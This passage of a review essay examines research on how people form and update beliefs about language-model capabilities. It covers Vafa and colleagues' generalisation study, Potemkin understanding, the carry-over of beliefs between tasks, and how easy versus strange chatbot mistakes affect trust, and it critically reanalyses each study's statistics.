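Vafa and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting whether a person would change their belief. They scored each by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the model got the first question right | 0.599 |
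| The same, plus whether both questions are on the same subject | 0.688 |
| BERT, trained on the survey data | 0.812 |
| Llama-2 7B, trained on the survey data | 0.755 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey data | 0.787 |
| GPT-3.5, with ten examples in the prompt | 0.537 |
| GPT-4, with ten examples in the prompt | 0.640 |

BERT, a language model from 2018, is far smaller than the others in the table. Its success shows that people's inferences follow a pattern that a program can learn from the wording of the questions. Vafa and colleagues also suggest that some of the relevant information is lost as language models grow. The table is weak evidence for this, because BERT and the Llama models trained on thousands of judgments while the GPT models saw ten. The larger of the two Llama models did better than the smaller one with the same training data.

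An AUC of 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs. The test consisted of pairs from the two extremes of an earlier version's predictions, which should be easier to tell apart than pairs from the middle. BERT also predicted only whether a belief would change, not by how much.

The researchers ran BERT twice on each of 10,000 random question pairs, once as if the language model had answered the first question correctly and once as if it had not. On average, BERT predicted a 0.46 chance of a belief change after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The survey responses showed the same tendency.

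Greater sensitivity to mistakes need not be a bias. As the worked example in the first section showed, failing an easy task can be stronger evidence about an agent than passing one. Someone who expects a chatbot to get most things right learns more from an error than from a correct answer because the error is more surprising. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that people were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

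Some of BERT's predictions also match the ability model. It predicts that people are unlikely to change their minds about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question after it gets a basic question about colour right, but more likely to after it gets the colour question wrong. *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), MIT's announcement of the research, includes only the first half of this pattern, as a belief that performance on simple questions has little bearing on complex ones. Vafa and colleagues warn that these are interpretations of individual examples and don't hold everywhere.

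Some participants explained their answers in writing, and not all of them were thinking about difficulty. One reasoned as the ability model describes, writing that "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Another relied on a belief about computers, writing, "This question is just math, it should know". A third assumed that a model would do badly on questions that anyone could answer by searching online. People seem to combine what they know about other people with their own theories of what a language model is.

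### Scoring a model against people's beliefs

The researchers next asked how well these beliefs match what models can do. They gave eight models the same questions and scored each pairing of a belief with an outcome:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. If the belief is 70%, a right answer adds 0.7 to the score and a wrong answer adds 0.3 × α, since the person had 30% doubt. The researchers average the scores over many pairs and divide by the highest average possible, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

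The parameter α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A user who thinks the model has probability b of being right can expect a benefit of b from right answers and a harm of α × (1 − b) from wrong ones. Relying on the model is worthwhile when the benefit is at least as large as the harm, which means b ≥ α / (1 + α). The user therefore needs to be at least 50% sure the model is right when α = 1, and at least 99% sure when α = 99.

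| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7 billion) | 0.495 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7 billion) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13 billion) | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

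GPT-4 has the highest score at the 50% threshold and the lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to ask them when the stakes are high. Ashesh Rambachan, a coauthor, told MIT that models that are improving "can almost trick people into thinking they will perform well on related questions".

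### What the score measures when mistakes are costly

At the 99% threshold, right answers barely affect the score. Suppose GPT-4 gets 75 out of 100 questions right. Each right answer has a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 99, so the wrong answers make up 97% of the total weight. The score is therefore very close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong, which is about 38% for GPT-4 and about 39% for Alpaca.

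Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.5 at any threshold. At the 99% threshold, all eight models score well below this because the beliefs are too optimistic about questions that the models get wrong. Someone who was certain that GPT-4 would always fail would score 0.97 at that threshold. The measure mainly rewards pessimism there, so a high score doesn't show whether a person knows where the model fails or distrusts it everywhere.

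The two columns together also give a rough estimate of how well the beliefs separate GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. If its accuracy is 75%, the scores imply an average belief of about 63% for the questions it gets wrong and 64% for those it gets right. If its accuracy is 70% or 80%, the two averages are still within three points of each other. So the beliefs barely predict which questions GPT-4 will fail, as expected if seeing one answer to a random question usually leaves people's beliefs unchanged. GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold then comes mostly from its higher accuracy, because when people are about 63% confident on every question, a model that is right more often agrees with them more often.

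The reversal also appears only for a user who demands very high confidence. The paper has two further columns, labelled 90% and 95%, and GPT-4 still comes first in the 90% column, with 0.408. These labels look wrong. At GPT-4's accuracy of 75%, the formula gives about 0.41 for a threshold of 95% and 0.39 for 98%, which match the printed scores, but about 0.44 for 90%. The paper's appendix uses 95% and 98% for a similar comparison. If those are the real thresholds, GPT-4 loses its lead only for someone who wants to be more than 95% sure.

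At the 99% threshold, the top and bottom models are 1.3 percentage points apart. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions and gave no standard errors. If GPT-4 got a quarter of these wrong, its score depends on about 125 beliefs. If those beliefs had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the gap between any two models could easily be chance. But the eight models rank almost in reverse order at the 50% and 99% thresholds, which suggests a real if small effect. Weighted cross-entropy, an alternative scoring rule in the appendix, also puts GPT-4 first at 50% and last at 99%, but it scores the same kind of simulated beliefs, so it adds little independent support.

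### Simulated beliefs about unnamed models

The beliefs behind these scores are simulated, not reported by survey participants. The survey covered only a small part of the possible pairs, so the researchers used BERT to fill in the rest. When BERT predicts no change, the simulated person keeps their original belief. Otherwise the belief moves, by an amount that depends on BERT's prediction, towards the average that survey participants reported after a right or a wrong answer.

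This procedure suggests a simple reason for GPT-4's low score at 99%. GPT-4 gets the first question right more often than Alpaca does, so simulated people raise their belief in it more often and trust it slightly more on the next question, even when it fails. A better model would therefore score slightly lower on this measure even if its mistakes were spread randomly across questions. People are right to trust a model more after seeing it succeed, but this also makes them somewhat more confident in its remaining errors. Vafa and colleagues' idea of false confidence is a stronger claim, since it requires the model to fail on questions where its successes lead people to expect correct answers.

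Llama-2 70B correctly worked out how much of an increase in income a household would spend. Participants who saw the right answer became more confident that a model could evaluate a short sum with brackets and negative numbers, but Llama-2 got the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked which position a football player ended up in after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about another player. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

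The lack of names matters because people's expectations depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a web page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Whether the model met people's expectations predicted how their impressions of it changed, but how well the work went did not. In the calculation by Vafa and colleagues, a simulated user starts with the same belief about Alpaca and GPT-4. Real users of GPT-4 would have known that it was the leading model of its time, and might have trusted it more from the start.

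Participants also saw only one answer before revising their beliefs, while regular users see hundreds. Rambachan told MIT that people may get better at predicting models as they use them more. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, also by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), participants saw ten answers per task, and their beliefs moved in the right direction but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Vafa and colleagues note that one could combine several single-answer judgments with Bayes' rule, but only under assumptions they did not test.

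### Predicting people and predicting models

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix does not use the simulation. The researchers collected 300 answers from 15 people, along with answers from language models, on high school chemistry and on logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Survey participants then made the usual predictions, knowing that an answer might come from a person or an AI system but not which. They therefore applied the same rule to both, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the answers.

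Across 585 pairs, participants predicted people's performance better than language models'. When participants were at least 70% confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person than from a model. When they were at most 30% confident, it was wrong more often if it came from a person.

MIT's announcement presents it as a general finding that participants "did quite well" at predicting people and "much worse" at predicting language models. The only support is a small experiment with 15 people and two subjects, and Vafa and colleagues limit their own conclusion to that set of questions, models and participants. I still think the experiment is better evidence for their main idea than the scores for GPT-4, because it uses beliefs that people actually held and tests the same rule on both people and language models. The result also fits the human projection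 that Dreyfuss and Raux found.

### Definitions, explanations and the tasks people bring

No one seems to have repeated the scoring with models from 2025 or 2026. Reusing the same questions would be difficult if newer models rarely got them wrong, since a model with 95% accuracy would make only 25 mistakes in 500 pairs. Later studies have instead examined particular inferences that people draw from an answer.

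One such inference is that someone who can define an idea understands it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. In the paper, a set of questions is a "keystone" if nobody who misunderstands the concept in a way people do could answer them all correctly. A short exam works for people because there are few common ways to misunderstand a concept like the haiku, and each one shows up quickly. A model that passes the keystone questions and then misuses the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend.

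Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, the models got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no answers wrong (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing).

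The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This is plausible for haiku, but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to judge whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias. Some people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would surely miss it in a Reddit post about a quarrel.

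So far, there is little evidence that seeing a model's reasoning helps people predict its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each condition, a two-point difference could be due to chance.

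Records of actual use suggest that people do choose tasks with some skill. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report examined conversations with Claude from November 2025 and found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the report, compares this with a fixed set of tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. On METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about two hours. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the equivalent task length was about 19 hours.

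Part of the difference is that users bring tasks they expect Claude to do well, so accuracy was higher on the tasks people chose than on a fixed set. The opposite happened to the broader model in the calculus example. But users also split long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way, which a fixed test doesn't allow, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The success rates may also be too high, since Anthropic measured them by having Claude answer questions about each conversation.

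## Carrying beliefs from one ability to another

Someone who has used a chatbot to correct the grammar in ten emails knows a good deal about its grammar but nothing about its travel planning. The survey by Vafa and colleagues measured what people infer from a single answer. Regular users have seen far more answers, but often for only a few kinds of task. Their expectations for a new kind of task depend on how closely they think it is related to the abilities they have already seen.

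### Ten grammar fixes and a travel plan

Suppose an assistant is either good or poor at grammar, and either good or poor at planning trips. An assistant that is good at grammar corrects 95% of sentences properly, and one that is poor at it corrects 60%. A good planner produces a workable plan 90% of the time, and a poor one 30%. The user thinks good and poor are equally likely for each ability, so at first they give a travel plan a 60% chance of working.

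The assistant then corrects ten sentences without a mistake. This is about 99 times as likely if it is good at grammar as if it is not, since (0.95 / 0.60)^10 ≈ 99, so the user becomes 99% sure that it is good. Their new estimate for the travel plan depends on the correlation they assume between the two abilities. If the correlation is 0, skill at grammar is no evidence of skill at planning, and if it is 1, an assistant good at one is always good at the other.

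| Assumed correlation | Estimate after ten correct grammar fixes | After one failed travel plan as well | After three failed plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 48% | 31% |
| 1 | 89% | 86% | 43% |

If the assistant is a poor planner, the right estimate is 30%. A user who assumes no correlation gets close to it after a failure or two. A user who assumes a perfect correlation hardly reacts to the first failure, because they weigh it against ten correct grammar fixes. After three failures, they have mostly lost faith in the travel plans, but they also think the assistant is probably poor at grammar, even though it has made no grammar mistakes.

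### Estimating the abilities people attribute to an AI system

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured how strongly people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated. In January 2023 they recruited 203 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. Participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four on each of art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed their own score and a partner's. Half had an "AI system" as their partner and half had another person, with a name such as Anna. Two-thirds then saw both real scores, and the rest saw neither. More accurate guesses about the partner earned a bonus of up to $2.

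The human partners were the five best and five worst performers from an earlier pilot with 34 people. For the AI partners, the researchers ran three sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and three set-ups of GPT-3, then picked models topic by topic to match the human partners' scores. The "AI system" could therefore be one model for art history and another for mathematics, and its scores gave participants no reason to judge it differently from a person.

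Item response theory normally estimates ability and difficulty from real scores, but Kelly and colleagues also fitted it to participants' guesses. A participant's guesses about their own scores show how able they think they are and how hard they think each set is. Their guesses about the partner's scores show how able they think the partner is and how hard they think the partner finds each set. The researchers could then test which version of the model best predicted guesses that had not been used to fit it.

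### What participants believed about their partners

Participants who never saw any scores expected the AI system to score 3.0 points out of 12 higher than they had, on average, and another person to score only 0.8 points higher. Those who saw scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the high-scoring AI system about 0.6 points above an equally good person, and the low-scoring one about 0.2 points above. They thought the high-scoring AI system was 27 percentage points more likely than they were to answer questions about cities correctly, compared with 16 points for a high-scoring person.

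They also expected its abilities to be closely correlated. Kelly and colleagues compared a version of the model in which the partner has one ability with a version in which it has a separate ability for each of the four topics. The four-ability version was better at predicting participants' guesses in the last four sets, so people do notice strengths and weaknesses, but the gain was small. For AI partners, the four-ability version gave the guesses people made a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the one-ability version and 8% for picking a score at random. Participants expected much higher correlations between the four abilities in AI partners than in human ones, even when they had seen every score, although the real correlations were similar for both.

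After the first round with the low-scoring AI system, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics, although their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. Failures in one ability lowered their estimates for the others, as in the last row of the travel example. By the fourth round, the estimates were still too close to the system's overall average. However, each topic had come up only four times and the estimates had not settled, so a longer experiment might have found more learning.

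Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people use themselves as a guide when judging a partner. They compared three versions of the model. In the first, participants assume that the partner has their own ability and finds the same sets hard. In the second, they assume that the partner finds the same sets hard but has a different ability. In the third, they judge the partner's ability and difficulties separately from their own. The first version predicted participants' guesses worse than chance, so people do not simply assume that others perform as they do.

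For human partners, the best-fitting model gave the partner a different ability from the participant's but kept the same difficulties. For AI partners, that model also fitted best among participants who saw no scores, by a small margin, while a model with separate difficulties fitted slightly better among those who saw them. This is consistent with people first assuming that an AI system finds the same things hard as they do but has more ability, then relying less on their own sense of difficulty once they see results. The margins are too narrow to support a stronger conclusion.

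Participants who thought they had done badly on a set also guessed a lower score for another person, but they barely lowered their guess for the AI system. They could still have been using their own sense of difficulty, because under the item response formula an agent with enough ability does well on hard sets as well as easy ones. Suppose a participant gives themselves a 40% chance per question on one set and 80% on another. Adding the extra ability that participants attributed to the high-scoring AI system on cities raises these to 79% and 96%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 17.

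The experiment covered only trivia, and the models were far weaker than today's chatbots. Participants judged a partner by its total score on each set but did not use the partner for anything.

### One assistant, three tasks

The 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, with 240 American adults recruited on Prolific, comes closer to ordinary use because a single assistant helped with three different tasks. Participants looked for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order, with ten questions per task. The researchers prepared the assistant's answers in advance to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next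 one right. They also gave an estimate at the start of each task, before seeing the assistant attempt it.

Because the tasks were unrelated, Biswas and colleagues considered it rational for participants to start each one with fresh beliefs. But participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis.

These figures mix carry-over with differences between people. Some people give high estimates for everything, so their final belief in one task and their first belief in the next will both be high even if they learn nothing from the first. An analysis in the appendix removes such differences by comparing each person only with themselves, and there the carry-over falls to 0.4 points per 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That comparison probably underestimates carry-over, because someone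 who happens to start the second task too optimistic will tend to end it optimistic too, and the comparison then pairs a high final belief with a fall in the starting estimate for the third task.

The random order of the tasks gives a cleaner test, because chance decided whether a participant had just watched the assistant succeed or fail. Each extra 10 points of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points, so coming from the picture task (90% right) instead of the grammar task (30% right) raised it by about 5 points. Early impressions do carry over, but the effect clearly caused by experience is modest. A participant's general attitude mattered more. Each additional point on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automated systems went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher.

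The effect on behaviour was smaller still. When participants' belief in the assistant was 10 points higher, the odds that they let it answer were roughly 20% higher. Someone who would otherwise hand over half the questions would hand over about 52% after a 5-point carry-over. At the same level of belief in the assistant, participants who were more confident in their own ability kept more questions for themselves.

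The assistant's accuracy levels limit what the experiment can show about chatbots. The researchers ranked the tasks by benchmark results, including a strict test of grammar correction, but many users would expect a chatbot to be best at grammar. And because the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, the experiment can't separate the effect of its accuracy from the effect of the task.

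### Not updating and updating a little

Within each task, participants updated at about half the Bayesian rate on average, but different patterns of individual updating could produce this average. If the evidence calls for a rise of 10 points, the average rise would be 5 if everyone moved by 5, or if half the people moved by 10 and the rest didn't move.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas et al.) reanalyzes the same data to separate whether people changed their reports from how much they changed them. Among the third of reports that changed, the estimates moved at 95% of the Bayesian rate. This figure probably overstates how well people learn, because it leaves out small changes of mind that participants did not report. But the analysis does show that the average combines many reports that stayed the same with a smaller number that changed a lot.

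The researchers then fitted a range of simple rules to each participant's sequence of ten estimates in each task. In the main comparison, "never changes" was the best description of 233 of the 656 sequences, more than any other rule. But people did not divide neatly into those who learn and those who don't:

| Number of tasks in which "never changes" fitted best | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| None | 125 |
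| One | 45 |
| Two | 28 |
| All three | 42 |

These labels are rough. The method correctly identified only 60% of the sequences that the researchers simulated from the no-change rule. Participants' familiarity with AI, trust in automation and own accuracy did not predict their group.

Participants who adjusted their estimates became more accurate, though slowly. Their estimates were about 31 points away from the assistant's actual accuracy at the start of a task and 21 points away after ten answers. Participants who never moved the slider in any of the three tasks started and ended about 30 points off, even though the assistant's results surprised them about as much as they surprised everyone else. Changes were most common in the first three answers of a task, much as Kelly's participants learned most in the early sets.

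### When abilities do go together

Ignoring success on one task when predicting success on another is rational only if the two are unrelated. For language models in general, they are related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks had enough overlapping results to compare, and every pair of them was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. For 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, a single overall score could account for 90% of the variation between models, compared with typically 40–60% of the variation between people taking batteries of mental tests.

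Much of that 90% comes from progress over time, since older models do badly on everything and newer ones do well. The share fell to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. But Krakauer warns that four models are too few to establish a change, and cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models.

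Kelly's participants therefore had some reason to expect an AI system's abilities to be more closely linked than a person's. They were wrong about the partners in the experiment because the researchers had picked those partners to resemble people. They had less justification for changing their minds so little after seeing 16 sets of scores.

When abilities are correlated, a model that is better than others at grammar is probably also better than others at planning, but users may wrongly conclude that it plans as well as it corrects grammar. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), AI systems differ in their overall level but have similar profiles. Language is among their strongest abilities, while planning actions and simulating their results is among the weakest. A user who moves from grammar to travel plans is therefore relying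 on a weaker ability, whichever system they use.

Grammar is also a poor test for telling current chatbots apart. If good ones correct 99% of ordinary sentences and poor ones 98%, a good one is only 1.1 times as likely as a poor one to correct ten in a row. Even if the user assumes that grammar and planning are perfectly correlated, their estimate for the travel plan should rise only from 60% to 62%. They would learn more by checking one travel plan for a city they know well.

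Even within one task, a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid opening a box that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as a picture and 0.99 when a text description came with the picture, even though the text added no information. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well with pictures and text. They had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and scored 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version.

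## Reactions to easy and strange mistakes: a diagram generator and a parenting chatbot

When a chatbot botches a travel plan, the user can see what kind of mistake it made. It might have left too little time between trains, as a rushed person could, or scheduled lunch on another continent. Long before today's chatbots, psychologists were asking whether the second kind of mistake does more to reduce people's trust in a machine.

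By 2006 researchers had tested how mistakes on easy tasks affect people's trust in an automated aid that helps them search for targets. In one experiment the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another it made mistakes either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and some versions raised false alarms instead of missing targets. In both experiments, people trusted the aid less when it made mistakes on easy trials.

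*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) explains this pattern with attribution theory, a psychological account of how people decide what caused an event. Observers can blame a failure partly on the task if it is hard, but if the task is easy, they blame the system and expect it to fail again.

Candrian and Scherer asked 657 people to forecast the prices of stocks or of cryptocurrencies, and described cryptocurrencies as much less stable. A system gave advice that was nearly perfect for five rounds and then off by almost 20% in the sixth. Trust after the mistake averaged 66.6 out of 100 for cryptocurrencies and 63.2 for stocks, a statistically significant but small difference. The system's label made a slightly larger difference. Trust averaged 67.1 among participants told that the advice came from an "AI" system and 62.7 among those told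 that the same forecasts came from an "algorithmic" system. Candrian and Scherer think people expect AI to adapt and a rule-based program to repeat its mistakes. If so, findings about older aids may not carry over fully to chatbots.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

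All these experiments varied how hard the task was. But a mistake can also be strange however hard the task is, because no person would have misunderstood the question that way.

### Useless answers about car seats and chicken salad

Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData, a website about pregnancy and child-rearing created by the economist Emily Oster. It gives prewritten answers from a set of short questions and answers that a language model condensed from the site's material and ParentData's staff then checked. When a parent types a question, Dewey scores its similarity to each stored question and displays the answer to the closest match, if the score is high enough. Its typical mistake is therefore to give a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask.

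Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations and looked for pairs in which two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Some parents rated how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5. Others estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way, which the researchers call the answer's reasonableness. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers had the same median usefulness (1 or 2) but differed in reasonableness, shown here as the median estimate.

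| What the parent wanted to know | Topic of the stranger answer | Topic of the more reasonable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which car seat is best | Brands of baby food (0.5%) | Where to install a car seat (13%) |
| Whether chicken salad is safe in pregnancy | Chicken liver (3%) | Salad greens (23%) |
| How COVID in pregnancy affects the fetus | Birth at 37 weeks (6%) | COVID and fertility (19%) |
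| Whether a baby with COVID will be all right | COVID vaccines for infants (10%) | COVID during pregnancy (20%) |
| How soon after a birth one can get pregnant again | The fertile days around ovulation (12%) | When to resume sex (24.5%) |

Parents thought few people would make even the more reasonable mistakes, so the experiment compares odd mistakes with very odd ones. The pairs are also imperfectly matched on usefulness. The more reasonable answer had the higher mean usefulness in all five pairs, by 0.3 points on average. None of these gaps is statistically significant on its own, but only about 26 parents rated each conversation, which is too few to detect a small difference. Dreyfuss and Raux adjust for usefulness in their analysis.

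In the summer of 2024, each of 905 Americans who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive read five conversations with Dewey, the parenting chatbot. The first three answers were useful, such as one about cold medicine in pregnancy. The last two were useless and came from two pairs of useless answers. A random 451 participants saw the more reasonable answer from each pair, and the other 454 saw the stranger one. After each conversation, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, with a small bonus for accurate estimates, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. At the end they chose between a link to Dewey and a link to more than 500 parenting articles.

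Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but after strange mistakes the drop in estimated accuracy was 80% larger and the drop in trust was 75% larger. Participants who saw strange mistakes put Dewey's accuracy about 14 percentage points lower than the others did after the first useless answer, and about 17 points lower after the second.

Participants who saw the more reasonable mistakes were also more likely to choose the link to Dewey (49%, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones). Dreyfuss and Raux then matched participants' internet addresses with Dewey's records. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) had asked Dewey a question. These numbers are small, and the method misses anyone who later used a different internet connection, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in links chosen.

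Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and parents rate a large majority of its answers as highly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux see human projection here, except that people projected similarity instead of difficulty. To a parent, car seats and baby food have little in common, so an adviser who confuses them must be incompetent. Dewey measures similarity differently, and by its measure the baby food question was the closest match it had.

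### Bids for a diagram generator

Anthis and colleagues tested easy and hard mistakes on a task closer to office work. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in presentations. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a branch or loop. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch of the intended result and a written request, and earned $0.10 if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

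The researchers varied the tool's mistakes by group. It failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors.

To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants to bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, writing the requests themselves. Each successful diagram earned $0.50. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to the participant. Someone who cares only about the money and thinks the tool has an 80% chance of success should bid $0.40, since any lower price offers a profit on average.

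Seeing more errors reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, and the difference, reported as $0.01 after rounding, was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The researchers had also expected the difficulty of the failed tasks to matter more when there were several errors, but it did not.

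The last column of the table below divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants vary, to put the two experiments on a common scale. The intervals and standardised differences are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors. Those for the diagram tool are rough because the published figures are rounded.

| Outcome | How much lower after the strange or easy mistakes | 95% interval | In standard deviations |
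| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated accuracy of Dewey, after one useless answer | 13.8 points | 9.6 to 18.0 | 0.43 |
| Trust in Dewey (1 to 7), after one useless answer | 0.76 | 0.52 to 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Choosing the link to Dewey | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 | 0.19 |
| Using Dewey within three weeks | 2.1 points | 0.1 to 4.1 | 0.14 |
| Rating of how useful AI is, diagram study | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.15 |
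| Bid for the diagram tool | about $0.01 | −$0.01 to $0.04 | about 0.1 |

The effects on what people did are much closer than the two studies' headlines suggest. A $0.04 difference in bids would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the diagram study can't rule out an effect as large as the one on parents' choice of link.

### Why the results differ

The diagram study was too small to settle the question. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample that would reliably detect a difference of about $0.05, but two additional errors lowered bids by only $0.02 or $0.03. If making errors on simple diagrams lowered bids as much as making two more errors, the study would have had only a little more than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference.

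They also tested whether making errors on easy tasks instead of hard ones lowered bids about as much as making two extra errors on hard tasks. Bids after three easy errors and five hard errors were close enough to pass, while bids after one easy error and three hard errors narrowly missed. But the test allowed a margin of $0.05, and the entire drop from one error to five was $0.06, so passing is weak evidence that the effects are equal.

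Bids were also not very sensitive to the tool's success rate. For someone who cares only about the money, bids of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, when the tool had just succeeded 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Participants had good reasons to bid low, since they had to write the requests themselves, which takes effort and could go wrong. But a 40-point fall in the success rate lowered the implied chance by only 12 points, so the effect of a subtler feature of the errors would be hard to detect.

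Before and after the task, participants answered questions such as whether AI increases their productivity. Errors on simple diagrams did lower these ratings more than errors on complex ones, by 0.09 points, but the difference is significant only in the one-sided test that Anthis and colleagues used throughout. The parents' reports also changed more than their behavior. Someone can think less of a tool after a silly mistake and still find it worth trying, particularly when trying it takes little effort.

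The two systems also made different kinds of mistakes. Failing to draw three boxes in a row is embarrassing, but a person could draw seven boxes and a loop without much trouble, only more slowly. Because the two diagrams differ little in difficulty for people, failing on the simple one is only slightly more damning. Dewey's strange answers, by contrast, were on a different subject from the question.

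Participants in the diagram study also had more evidence. They saw ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, so they didn't need to judge the tool's general ability from the nature of one mistake. The parents saw five answers and no overall score, and both mistakes came at the end, just before they chose a link. Many real users of Dewey have little experience with it (about 16,000 people had about 24,000 recorded conversations in the first four months of 2024), so early mistakes may strongly affect their opinion of it.

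Average bids could also hide sensible learning. A participant who saw the tool fail the five simplest diagrams and succeed at the five most complex might bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. These changes would largely cancel out in the average, because the eight new diagrams included two easier ones, four in the middle and two harder ones. Anthis and colleagues compare overall averages, which can't show whether participants changed their bids this way.

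The researchers' explanation distinguishes alignment, which is how well a tool's strengths match what the user expected, from clarity, which is how sure the user is about what the tool can do. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know it is very good at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams were about as easy to notice as failures on complex ones, so participants could learn either pattern. The researchers expect reliance to fall more when errors follow something users don't notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, but they haven't tested this.

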